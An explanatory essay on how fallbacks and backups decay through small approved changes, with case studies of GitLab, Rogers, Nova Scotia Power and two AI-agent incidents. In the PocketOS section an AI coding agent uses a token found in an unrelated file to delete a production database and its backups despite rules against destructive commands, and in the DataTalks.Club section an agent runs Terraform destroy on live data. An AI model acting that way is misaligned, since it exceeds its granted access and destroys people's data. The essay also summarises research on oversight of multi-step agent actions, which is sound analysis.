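# How automation can remove a manual fallback through many small, approved steps

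## What a fallback needs in order to work

A fallback is the people, equipment, data and instructions that let an organisation keep working when its normal automated system is unavailable. Many organisations have one when they first automate a task, because their staff used to do it by hand. The fallback then goes unused, sometimes for years, while people move to other jobs and old accounts close. Each change may be sensible and approved, but after enough of them the fallback no longer works. The loss is hard to detect because no single change causes it.

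An electricity utility might send out its repair crews through dispatch software. Before the software, a dispatcher answered customers' calls, marked the faults on a wall map, wrote each job on a paper ticket and telephoned the nearest crew. The utility has kept the map, tickets and telephones in case the software fails. If it does, the dispatchers will need access to the room and to whatever system holds customers' addresses. Enough of them must know the paper routine, and the written instructions must match the current network. The telephones and radios must work. Somebody must have recent data, such as a list of the crews on shift. A particular person must also have the authority to declare the software down and put everyone on paper, so that the shift doesn't lose time waiting for permission. Each of these is a fallback condition, meaning one thing the fallback needs in order to work.

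Grid operators in North America have a binding list of this kind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (2017) covers the loss of a control centre, the place from which operators run the high-voltage network. Each operator must have a written plan that describes the backup's tools for watching the grid, its data links, voice communications, power supply, and physical and computer security. The plan must also specify who decides to switch to the backup, which must be fully running within two hours. Operators must keep a copy of the plan at both sites, so that they still have one if they have to abandon the main building.

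The two-hour limit matters as much as the list. Readiness is the probability that a fallback would work, within a stated time, if the organisation called on it today, and that probability can change completely with the time stated. Nova Scotia Power, a Canadian utility, suffered a cyberattack in March 2025. Customers kept their electricity and their meters still recorded accurately, but the meters could no longer send readings to the billing system. In October, Nova Scotia Power (2025) told its regulator that it had switched to manual meter reads, estimated bills and manual financial processes. The manual reads needed people, and several dozen contractors started work only in July, according to a report by the local radio station 98.9 XFM, *Nova Scotia Power to have power meters read manually* (2025). By 1 December about 75 per cent of customers had had at least one reading, according to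 a later filing by Nova Scotia Power.

Automatic billing was still not back to normal in February 2026, when Global News' *N.S. utility says billing issues will be fixed in March* (2026) reported that some customers had received bills up to three times higher than a year before. It also reported that the utility had by then hired 100 people to read meters, and that about 84 per cent of January's bills were based on an accurate reading. The fallback got most customers a real reading within a year, but in March 2025 it was almost entirely unprepared to supply real readings for the next month's bills.

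### Removal, decay and absence

Removing a fallback is a decision by someone with the power to end it, so afterwards there is a date, a reason and a person to ask. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Klarna, a payments company that put an AI assistant on its customer-service chats in 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a reported average of eleven for human agents. Klarna let its workforce shrink. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna knew which decision it had to reverse, but such a reversal takes more than switching the software off. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect the old capability to return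 by itself, even though the skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge have gone.

Absence means the organisation never had a fallback. A taxi firm that started as a phone app may never have employed a dispatcher, so it would have no manual process to return to in an outage. Sometimes absence is deliberate. Under the grid standard, an operator that unexpectedly loses its backup centre does not need to have a third. It must give its regional authority a plan for restoring the backup only if it expects the loss to last more than six months.

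A fallback decays when one or more of its conditions lapse without anyone deciding to give it up. It still appears in the emergency plan, and people still count on it. Some conditions lapse because of something a person does, such as closing a login that nobody has used for ninety days. Others lapse through neglect, as when an old server never gets a security patch or nobody renews a certificate (a digital file that one computer uses to prove its identity to another) before it expires. At the utility, both kinds of decay could affect every condition of the paper routine.

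| Fallback condition | Lost through an action | Lost through an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An administrator closes the dispatchers' idle login to the address database | Nobody renews the certificate on the old database server |
| Trained people | A manager moves the last experienced dispatcher to another department | Nobody teaches the paper routine to new recruits |
| Current instructions | A clean-up of shared folders deletes the manual | Nobody corrects the crews' telephone numbers |
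| Working equipment | The facilities team cancels the landlines to save money | Nobody replaces the radio batteries |
| Recent data | An engineer turns off the nightly printout of crews on shift | Nobody adds the new substation to the wall map |
| Authority to switch | A reorganisation abolishes the duty manager's post | Nobody names a deputy for the holidays |

The actions in the middle column leave a record, such as a ticket, an email or a log entry, but the omissions usually don't, because nobody files a request to leave batteries unreplaced. Even a reviewer who reads every change request carefully will miss them, so somebody has to test the equipment itself, for example by checking that a radio turns on.

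### Readiness as a product

Suppose that a fallback needs all of its conditions at once, and that each holds or fails independently of the rest. If *p*₁ is the probability that the first condition holds, *p*₂ the probability that the second does, and so on up to *p*ₙ, then readiness is their product:

R = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

With six conditions, each 95 per cent likely to hold, R is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. An auditor who examined only one condition would find 95 per cent. If any condition has a probability of zero, R is zero, however good the others are. For example, well-trained dispatchers with an up-to-date map cannot dispatch anyone if the telephones are dead.

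The same arithmetic applies to a series of changes. If each change cuts readiness by 3 per cent of its current level, readiness falls to 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent of its starting level, after 20 changes, and below half after 23. Limiting the size of each change does not limit the total loss. A stricter reviewer who refuses any change that cuts readiness by more than 1 per cent only delays the result, since 69 changes of 1 per cent also bring readiness below half.

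Conditions and fallbacks are often not independent, and a shared cause can make an estimate that assumes independence too low or too high. Within a single fallback, it makes the estimate of readiness too low. If the only threat to all six of the utility's conditions is that the company might close the old dispatch office, the six hold or fail together, and readiness is 95 per cent instead of 74. With two fallbacks, a shared cause makes the estimate too high. Two independent fallbacks, each 90 per cent ready, have a 1 per cent chance of both failing. If both depend on one telephone exchange, and the exchange is their only weak point, that chance is 10 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, makes the general point that an assessor learns less from the number of safeguards than from what they depend on.

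The worst dependence is between a fallback and the system it replaces. The dispatchers' telephones may work 99 days in 100, but if they run over the same network as the dispatch software, a network failure will disable both. So each probability in the product has to be the probability that the condition holds *given that the main system has failed*. A test run while the main system is working overstates that probability. The grid standard prohibits primary and backup control from depending on each other for the functions operators are obliged to maintain.

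The loss from one step can also depend on earlier steps, so no fixed percentage describes it. For example, if two logins open the utility's address database, closing one does no harm because the other still works, but closing the second then removes all access. An administrator who closes them a month apart can truthfully write "unused account" on both requests.

### How a reviewer can be right every time and miss the total

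In per-step review, a reviewer approves or refuses each change by itself. The reviewer compares the change's effect with a baseline, which is usually whatever state the previous change left behind. In the run of twenty changes above, the first takes readiness from 100 to 97 per cent of the starting level, a loss of three points. The twentieth takes it from about 56 to 54 per cent, a loss of less than two points, so the steps look milder in points as the fallback gets worse.

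The economist Alfred Kahn described the general pattern in 1966 and called it "the tyranny of small decisions". *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) retells Kahn's example of Ithaca, New York, where most people would have preferred to keep their passenger trains but chose, one journey at a time, to go by car, bus or aeroplane, and the service ended. Odum adds the example of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, without anyone asking whether the two states wanted to keep their marshes.

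American environmental rules once called the missing quantity "cumulative impact". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) defined it as the effect of an action added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. The definition expressly covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records its repeal.

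Inside an organisation, each change often has a different reviewer as well. The security team closes the login, the personnel department moves the dispatcher and the facilities team cancels the landlines. Each checks its change against its own responsibilities, and each may be right. But the paper dispatch routine depends on all three departments, and it may not be the responsibility of any of them.

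An experiment with AI systems gives some idea of how much a reviewer misses by seeing only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI system to send an outside auditor summary totals only. The system copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests from such systems, half of them harmless and half harmful. About two thirds of the harmful requests likewise looked fine unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps.

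Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55 per cent of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps let through 32.5 per cent. A third group, whose display organised the same facts around the combined effect of the steps, let through 24.2 per cent, although the difference between the last two groups could be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from supplying the facts rather than organising them. Supplying them also slightly reduced approvals of harmless requests, from 92 to 86 per cent.

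A reviewer who wants to protect a fallback has a harder job than those volunteers had, because the user in the experiment had written down what must not happen. Few utilities have written down a minimum readiness for their paper dispatch. Without that minimum, the reviewer has nothing to compare the total with, even if the log is complete.

### Why AI agents change the pace

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, changing settings or closing accounts. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a system that answers a question and stops from one that picks its own intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues without approval at every stage.

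Twenty changes of 3 per cent do the same damage whether they take two years or an afternoon, but over two years people have more chances to discover it. Somebody may notice that the wall map is out of date, or a practice run may show that the telephones are dead. The grid standard requires operators to test their backup once a year, for at least two continuous hours, and to update the plan within sixty days of a change to any part of it. These intervals suit an organisation that changes at a human pace. If agents make a year's worth of changes in a week, a successful test from last spring no longer shows that the backup works.

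The reviewer's attention is also limited. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with the full log. At 500 requests a day, reviewing with the full log would take more than five hours. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) predicts that where software repairs a flaw in seconds, people will remove the human approval step because it is a bottleneck. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the related argument that many institutions rely on large-scale action taking time, money or labour, as it used to, and that AI can reduce these requirements enough for the volume of actions to overwhelm them. One person reviewing a queue of change requests could be overwhelmed in the same way.

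Cleanup is also an obvious job to give an agent, and an idle fallback looks like something nobody needs. Its login has no recent activity, its server carries no traffic, and nobody has opened its manual for years. An agent told to close unused accounts would be following its instructions if it closed the dispatchers' login.

### Authority without an alternative

Recent papers on AI risk apply the same reasoning to whole institutions, and argue that people may keep formal authority over a system after losing any workable alternative to it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the legal right and physical access to switch an AI system off, but finds this increasingly difficult because important functions have no other way to run. The separate decisions to delegate may each have been reasonable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*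 (Chin, 2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens a system's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person can have all of these and still have nothing to switch to. The argument is conjecture when applied to a whole civilisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the outcome is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over all make it easier to stop using a system. The argument is much less speculative for a single company. In March 2025, Nova Scotia Power had the right to read its own meters by hand, but had to find people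 to do it first.

### When retiring a fallback is right

Retiring an unused fallback is often the right decision. An intruder can get in through an idle login, or more easily through an old, unpatched server. Practice also takes staff away from other work, so *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats preserving manual skill as an investment that a firm can choose to make or not. Some old methods are no longer needed. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, which hardly matters because anyone can buy matches, and matches work better. They consider such a loss acceptable if people can do more overall with the new tool than they could before.

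Whether a fallback is worth its upkeep depends partly on its readiness, so one in disrepair can look not worth keeping even when repairing it would be worthwhile. Suppose the utility's dispatch software fails badly once in twenty years, each failure costs $2 million, and the paper routine would avoid the whole cost if it worked. At 90 per cent readiness, the routine saves an expected $90,000 a year, which justifies $50,000 in annual upkeep. At 30 per cent, it saves only $30,000, and a manager who compares that with the same $50,000 will retire it. That decision is correct on those figures, but it would be better to compare the upkeep with what the routine would save after repair, less the cost of the repair. A manager who does not know that readiness was once 90 per cent has little reason to make that comparison.

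## Backups that had stopped working: GitLab in 2017 and PocketOS in 2026

An organisation can copy its database every night and still go for years without turning one of those copies back into a working database. Because the copying is so regular, it is easy to mistake the backup for a fallback in constant use. GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store code and track their work, had four procedures for copying the data on its servers. When it needed one of them on the night of 31 January 2017, the best copy its engineers could find was one that somebody had made that afternoon for a different purpose.

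### The wrong server

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the site ran on one primary database server, and a secondary server held a constantly updated copy and could take over if the primary failed. That evening the load on the primary rose sharply. Spammers probably caused much of it, but a background job was also trying to delete the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had discarded the records of changes the secondary needed to catch up. GitLab kept no archive of those records, so the engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy the whole database again.

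The copying program then seemed to hang. It was waiting, as it normally does, for the primary to start sending data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear, and the colleague who knew about it wasn't there. One engineer had planned to stop work for the night but stayed because of the copying problems. At about 23:30 the engineer suspected that files left over from earlier attempts were in the way and went to empty the directory again, but this time ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed after a second or two and halted the deletion. GitLab (2017) reported the next day that only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB was left.

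### Why each copy was no use

The engineers first looked for the nightly dump, a file of the database's full contents that a program called pg_dump was supposed to write and upload to Amazon's storage service. The storage folder was empty. The database ran on version 9.6 of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, but the copy of pg_dump was version 9.2, which stopped with an error when it tried to back up the newer database. GitLab's installation package had selected the old version automatically. The package supported both versions so that users could upgrade when they liked, and it chose between them by checking the machine for the database's own files. The dump ran on an application server, which had no such files, so the package used its default, 9.2.

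The failing job did produce an alarm. GitLab had set its scheduled jobs to send an email whenever one ended in an error. But GitLab also used DMARC, an email standard that lets a receiving server reject messages that may be forged, and the server rejected the job's emails because nobody had set them up to meet that standard. This security measure cut off the only warning, so to the staff a failed backup looked the same as a good one. Anyone who opened the storage folder could have seen the problem, and the mail system's administrators might have found the rejected messages in their logs, but neither check was anybody's job. GitLab concluded that nobody had regularly tested the dumps because the procedure had no owner. The folder may once have held good dumps. In its first report, GitLab suspected that another routine, which deleted old backups to save space, had deleted them.

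GitLab rented its servers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which can take a daily snapshot of a disk, a copy of everything on it at one moment. GitLab had turned snapshots on for the servers that stored its users' code, but not for the database servers. It assumed that its other backups were sufficient, and it knew that restoring a snapshot could be slow because one restore had taken more than a week. Whoever set up the database servers, or anyone who compared their settings with those of the code servers, could have noticed that snapshots were off. But no alarm for a failed backup could have alerted them, because no snapshot job had been set up for the database servers.

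The engineers could not recover the data from the secondary server either, because they had emptied it earlier that night. This was the correct, standard repair, but it left the primary with the only live version of the data until the new copy was complete. An alarm had reached people in this case, since the engineers were responding to a page about the lagging secondary. The page prompted them to rebuild the server but gave them no reason to check first for a recent dump. GitLab had never meant the secondary for disaster recovery, and a server that copies every change will also copy a mistaken deletion made through the database itself.

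GitLab recovered the site from a snapshot made for testing. Every 24 hours an automatic job took a snapshot of the live database and loaded it into staging, a separate copy of the site on which engineers try out changes. The job worked, but its latest snapshot was almost 24 hours old. At 17:20 that day, though, an engineer who wanted fresher data for a test had taken an extra snapshot by hand. According to GitLab's first report, the same engineer deleted the primary's data six hours later.

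Copying the data back from that snapshot took about 18 hours because GitLab kept staging on cheap, slow disks. The staging job had also removed the webhooks, which are automatic messages from the site to other services, so that a test copy would not send real ones. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from another copy of the snapshot. They finished at about 18:00 UTC on 1 February. GitLab had lost roughly six hours of database changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was on other servers and survived.

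Without the manual snapshot, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of changes. So when the fallback is a backup, readiness has to be defined by how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, as well as how soon it must be working again. If the limit were one hour's data, GitLab's readiness that night would have been zero.

Four independent backups would rarely all fail at once, so the number of procedures made GitLab look safer than it was. The procedures were technically quite separate, with different software and storage, but whether people used one depended on their confidence in another. GitLab left the disk snapshots off because it trusted the dumps, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the dumps worked.

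### PocketOS loses its database and its backups together

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume, or virtual disk, at a hosting company called Railway. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was wrong, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. To do that it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

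The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to the service. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's explanations after the event are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Railway agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

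Three earlier design choices made that one request so destructive. Railway deleted a volume's backups along with the volume, as its documentation stated. It waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested on its website, but carried out API deletions immediately. The token also had far more power than its purpose required. Crane blamed Railway for this, writing that it offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that it offered tokens limited to a single project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make this option obvious.

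Customers had already run into the first two of these. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny told Railway's forum that they often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the live one by mistake and losing its backups too. Another user answered that protecting the backups did not seem possible, and the advice was to keep a copy elsewhere. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the API while trying to fix a fault. A Railway employee explained that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on the website, and that this deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway had both facts in writing, but had treated them as the way the product worked.

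### What PocketOS lost and got back

Published accounts of the damage conflict, mostly because they date from different days. Crane's account dates from about 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, the newest it could find, and every reservation and new customer added after that backup was missing. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, reflects this stage and lists "significant data loss".

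On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the message and describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had all its data back. Decrypt's *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* mixes the periods before and after the recovery. It quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on having restored the data, then reports that PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup with large gaps. Most likely, PocketOS went without three months of records for about three days and then got them back.

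Railway could do this because it also keeps what it calls disaster backups at a separate site, in case a data centre fails. It makes them whether or not a customer has set up any backups. But PocketOS could hardly have planned on them. Crane did not know that they would help, and more than a day after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. The records were back by Monday, which was too late if PocketOS needed them by Saturday morning.

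Railway then made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, as it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of the backups themselves and promised to review how customers create tokens. These changes would have given PocketOS two days to undo the agent's request, but they do not cover every way of losing a database. Railway's *Backups* documentation still warns that wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, removes all its backups. Another customer lost an active business's bookings and financial records through a command inside the database, and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS (docrocket-mad, 2026, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not commands that a customer ran within a working database. The customer answered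 that Railway's post about PocketOS had arguably implied more protection than there was.

### How the two losses differ

GitLab's dumps needed a matching version of pg_dump, and at some point the versions stopped matching without anyone noticing. PocketOS's backups may well have been working on the morning of 24 April. If a bad software update had scrambled the database, the company might have restored it within minutes. But the backups shared a volume with the database, so they could help only after failures that left the volume intact, and a single figure for their readiness would have hidden that limit.

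Reviewers also faced a different problem in each case. Somebody at GitLab could have found the fault by opening a folder, whereas the danger at PocketOS came from a combination of choices that were each defensible. Keeping snapshots with the volume saves money, because Railway stores and charges for only the parts that have changed. Scripts that set up and remove software automatically rely on an API carrying out requests immediately. A reviewer who read only that a token was for managing web addresses would have had little reason to refuse it. To see the danger, the reviewer would have had to ask what else the token could delete and what would be left afterwards.

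The agent did more than expose an existing weakness. The damage that Friday would not have happened without its request, and Crane had given it written rules against destructive commands. But the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April shows that this kind of loss does not require an AI agent. Anyone with the same access who confused one volume with another could have done equal damage.

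### What a restore test proves

A similar accident two months earlier led its victim to start testing backups every day. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). On 26 February, he let the coding agent Claude Code manage the club's servers on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers according to a file listing what exists. The agent replaced that list with an older one of the live system, but Grigorev believed the list covered only some duplicates made by mistake earlier that evening. When the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, it deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic snapshots. AWS had kept a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

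Grigorev knew that a backup ran every night at 2 a.m. and had found the log entry for the last one, but had never fully tested a restore. Now, at about 3 a.m., a script builds a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second script runs a simple query on it, such as counting the rows in a table. If the query works, the script shuts the new database down but keeps it until the next day, so Grigorev always has a recently restored copy to switch to.

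A "backup succeeded" message means only that a program finished without meeting an error it was programmed to report. The file may still be empty, the current software may be unable to read it, or the only person with the password may have left. A restore test checks for all of these problems at once, because any of them would stop the restored database from answering a query. It also measures how long the restore takes and how old the restored data is. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified" and advises customers to record both figures. At GitLab in 2017, a test restore from the manual snapshot would have taken about 18 hours, and that result might have led somebody to move the copy to faster disks.

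How much a backup test proves depends on what it checks. Counting rows shows that a table is readable, but a month-old copy would also pass. After the outage, GitLab's engineers proposed a weekly test that would restore the newest backup and look for data in the tables of users, projects and issues. In June 2017 staff were still restoring backups by hand because automating the work had a lower priority, and GitLab's *Backup Appreciation Day 2017-06-02* (2017) describes this as a recurring occasion. GitLab now restores its main databases automatically every day and runs queries on the results. Every hour it also restores a randomly chosen disk of users' code and checks it for recent changes, which an old copy would not contain.

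GitLab also addressed the lack of warning that had hidden the failed dumps. It now triggers an alert when an expected backup is missing, even if the failed job sends no email. In August 2023, on the day of a database upgrade, GitLab (2023) recorded an alert that one database's last good backup was 33.58 hours old. An engineer linked the problem to the upgrade the same day, and no customer was affected. The restore tests also need monitoring. In GitLab's undated ticket *GPRD Backups are not being restored properly*, an engineer noted that the restore process had been failing for more than two weeks.

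Even a perfect restore test would not have revealed the danger to Grigorev or Crane. The DataTalks.Club snapshots would probably have restored without trouble on the afternoon of 26 February, but they were gone by midnight. A restore test shows only that a backup is usable while it exists, so the tested copy must be one that would survive the loss of the database. Grigorev therefore added a second safeguard, which he described in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* A nightly job exports the latest backup to separate storage that Terraform does not manage. The job's script can also turn the exported files back into a working database. Grigorev uses it to run experiments on real data, which also tests the independent copy.

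## Network upgrades reviewed one step at a time: Rogers in 2022 and the US air traffic network in 2026

The agents that deleted the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club databases worked with little formal review. A national telephone company normally reviews changes to its network much more closely. Engineers write a ticket for each change, and the company rates its risk to determine who must approve it and which tests come first. Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest telephone and Internet companies, used a process like this in July 2022, when a change rated low-risk passed review and cut off more than 12 million customers, most of them for about a day. Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because its engineers' repair tools ran over the network that had failed.

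The consultancy Xona Partners carried out an independent review for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, working mainly from Rogers's answers to its questions. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) has many blacked-out passages, but it explains both the crash and the slow repair.

### The filter and the flood

Like many large operators, Rogers carried its mobile, home and business services over one shared core network, partly to save money. In the weeks before the outage it was upgrading this core in seven phases, and it carried out the sixth in the early hours of Friday 8 July.

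A router forwards data towards its destination by looking up the next stop in a table of routes. Rogers's core routers carried traffic across the country, and its distribution routers connected the core to the networks that customers used. Routers keep their tables current by sending each other routes under sets of rules called protocols. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is used to share routes between different companies' networks, so a full BGP table covers the whole Internet. Routers inside a single company's network can use Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), which needs a much shorter list of routes.

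The distribution routers used both protocols, and Rogers's standard settings let them copy routes from BGP into OSPF. A policy filter, a table of rules about what may pass, limited the copying to the addresses of some old domain name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. In the sixth phase, Rogers wanted to put the addresses of newer servers into OSPF directly. Its staff deleted the old filter to clean up the configuration files.

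Rogers made the first deletion at 4:43 a.m. Without the filter, the standard settings caused the distribution routers to begin copying every route in the BGP table into OSPF. OSPF passes each new entry on through the network, so the core routers soon had more routes than their memory and processors could handle. Core equipment began failing within two minutes. By 4:58 the excess routes had overwhelmed every core router, and customers across Canada had no mobile service, home telephone or Internet.

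A limit on the number of routes that a core router accepts could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one. Xona Partners considers this an oversight, because other operators had made mistakes with BGP for years and the industry had developed standard protections against them. These included a second limit, on how many BGP routes a distribution router may copy into OSPF.

The deleted filter had therefore been substituting for the missing limits, although it probably did not look important. It was visibly there to let certain old addresses through, and the upgrade had given Rogers another way to handle addresses. But it also kept everything else out, which mattered more. An engineer tidying the files could easily mistake it for a leftover, just as an administrator might mistake the dispatchers' idle login for one.

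### How the rating fell from High to Low

Rogers rated the first change in the series High risk. After that change went well, it rated the following ones Medium, and by the sixth phase the rating was Low. The rating fell because Rogers calculated it with an algorithm that gave weight to earlier successes, and every earlier phase had finished without trouble, not because anyone had studied the deletion of the filter and found it harmless.

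Because the change was rated Low risk, staff did not have to examine it more closely, get approval from higher up or test it in a laboratory first. Rogers's process still included an audit of the settings, but the audit missed the mistake. According to Xona Partners, the industry norm is to treat any change to this kind of routing policy as high risk and test it in a laboratory, whatever happened in earlier phases.

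There is a reasonable case for an algorithm that counts successes. A company that changes its network every night doesn't have enough laboratory time or senior engineers' attention to test and review every ticket fully. If engineers have made the same change to hundreds of similar machines, another close inspection will rarely find anything, but it is hard to decide which changes count as the same.

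Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the earlier phases were such weak evidence here. Suppose that before the upgrade an engineer had some odds in mind that deleting the filter was dangerous. After five successful phases, the revised odds are:

new odds = old odds × P(five successes, if the deletion is dangerous) ÷ P(five successes, if the deletion is safe)

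The first five phases left the filter in place. They were equally likely to succeed whether the later deletion was dangerous or safe, so their success does not change the odds that it was dangerous. If the deletion deserved a High risk rating before the first phase, it still deserved one before the sixth.

This is slightly too strict, because some causes of failure are common to every phase. Five successes are some evidence that the team prepares carefully and that its tools work, which would matter in the sixth phase too. But they are no evidence that the core routers could handle a full BGP table, because nobody had sent them one.

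Five successes would have been a small sample even if the phases had been alike. A type of change that fails 45 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). After a long run of *n* successes and no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is about 3/*n*. Three hundred successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1 per cent.

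The approximation holds only if earlier attempts are representative of the next one. The equipment and settings must match, failures must appear soon enough to be counted, and one attempt's result must not depend on how many came before it. Replacing identical batteries in identical radios comes close to meeting these conditions. The phases of a network upgrade usually do not, because engineers divide the work into phases so that they can do different things in each.

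Testing the deletion on a laboratory copy of the network would have given Rogers far better evidence than the five successes. If the copy had the live network's settings and a realistic table of routes, deleting the filter there would probably have crashed the test routers within minutes. The Low rating made this test optional. Trying the deletion on a single live router first would have been a poor substitute, because the core began failing within two minutes of the first change.

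A risk rating also has to reflect the damage a failure would do, which past success does not reduce. Suppose the five successful phases really had cut the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. With 12 million customers on one core, the expected number cut off would still have been 240,000. A change to one neighbourhood's equipment could do less harm even if it were certain to fail.

The reviewers in the opening electricity utility example went wrong by ignoring earlier changes. Rogers's algorithm took earlier changes into account, but each successful change reduced the scrutiny of the next. A cumulative limit like those nuclear regulators use has the opposite effect, because every permitted change leaves less room for another.

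### Repair tools that ran over the broken network

Operators normally repair distant routers through a management network, which lets engineers log in, read error messages and change settings without travelling. Rogers ran its management network over the same core that carried customers' traffic. When the core crashed, engineers lost remote access to the routers they needed to examine, and Rogers had to send people to the equipment. The network operations centre, from which Rogers supervised the whole system, had no backup connection from another carrier, and neither did other critical sites.

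Calling those people was also difficult. Most staff used Rogers for their own mobile and Internet service, and the company had only a few SIM cards from other carriers. It obtained more and delivered them by hand so that staff at remote sites could talk to the emergency team. Xona Partners' timeline shows how much time the company lost as a result.

| Time since the filter's deletion | Event |
|---|---|
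| 2 minutes | Core equipment begins to fail |
| 15 minutes | The flood has overwhelmed all the core routers |
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 h 17 min | Rogers's chief technology officer alerts two rival carriers, Bell and TELUS |
| About 2 h | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 h 56 min | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency networks |
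| 4 h 11 min | Rogers sends its first message to customers, on Twitter |
| Nearly 5 h | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to remote sites |
| About 14 h | Engineers identify the cause |
| 26 h 17 min | The outage officially ends |

Lost access explains only part of the 14 hours. Rogers had made several changes during the same overnight maintenance period, and its incident team suspected two of them. Without the failed routers' error logs, the team could not easily tell which change to reverse. The technicians also focused at first on the core routers, which had crashed, although the fault was in the distribution routers. A second carrier at the operations centre would have helped them reach the logs sooner, but they would still have had several recent changes to choose between.

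Customers also had trouble calling an ambulance. A mobile phone that loses its network can usually make an emergency call through a competitor's. During the outage, Rogers's radio masts kept transmitting even though the core behind them had failed, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching. Some newer phones found another carrier automatically. Some calls also got through on Rogers's 2G and 3G networks when the core was partly working. Operators in several countries have been closing networks of this older kind.

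On an ordinary day, the management network would have passed almost any inspection, because an engineer could log in from home and reach every router. But every login required a working core. The utility's telephones would have the same weakness if they ran over the dispatch software's network. Rogers could have discovered this dependence on the core by tracing the connection's path on a network diagram, or by disconnecting the operations centre from the core for an hour.

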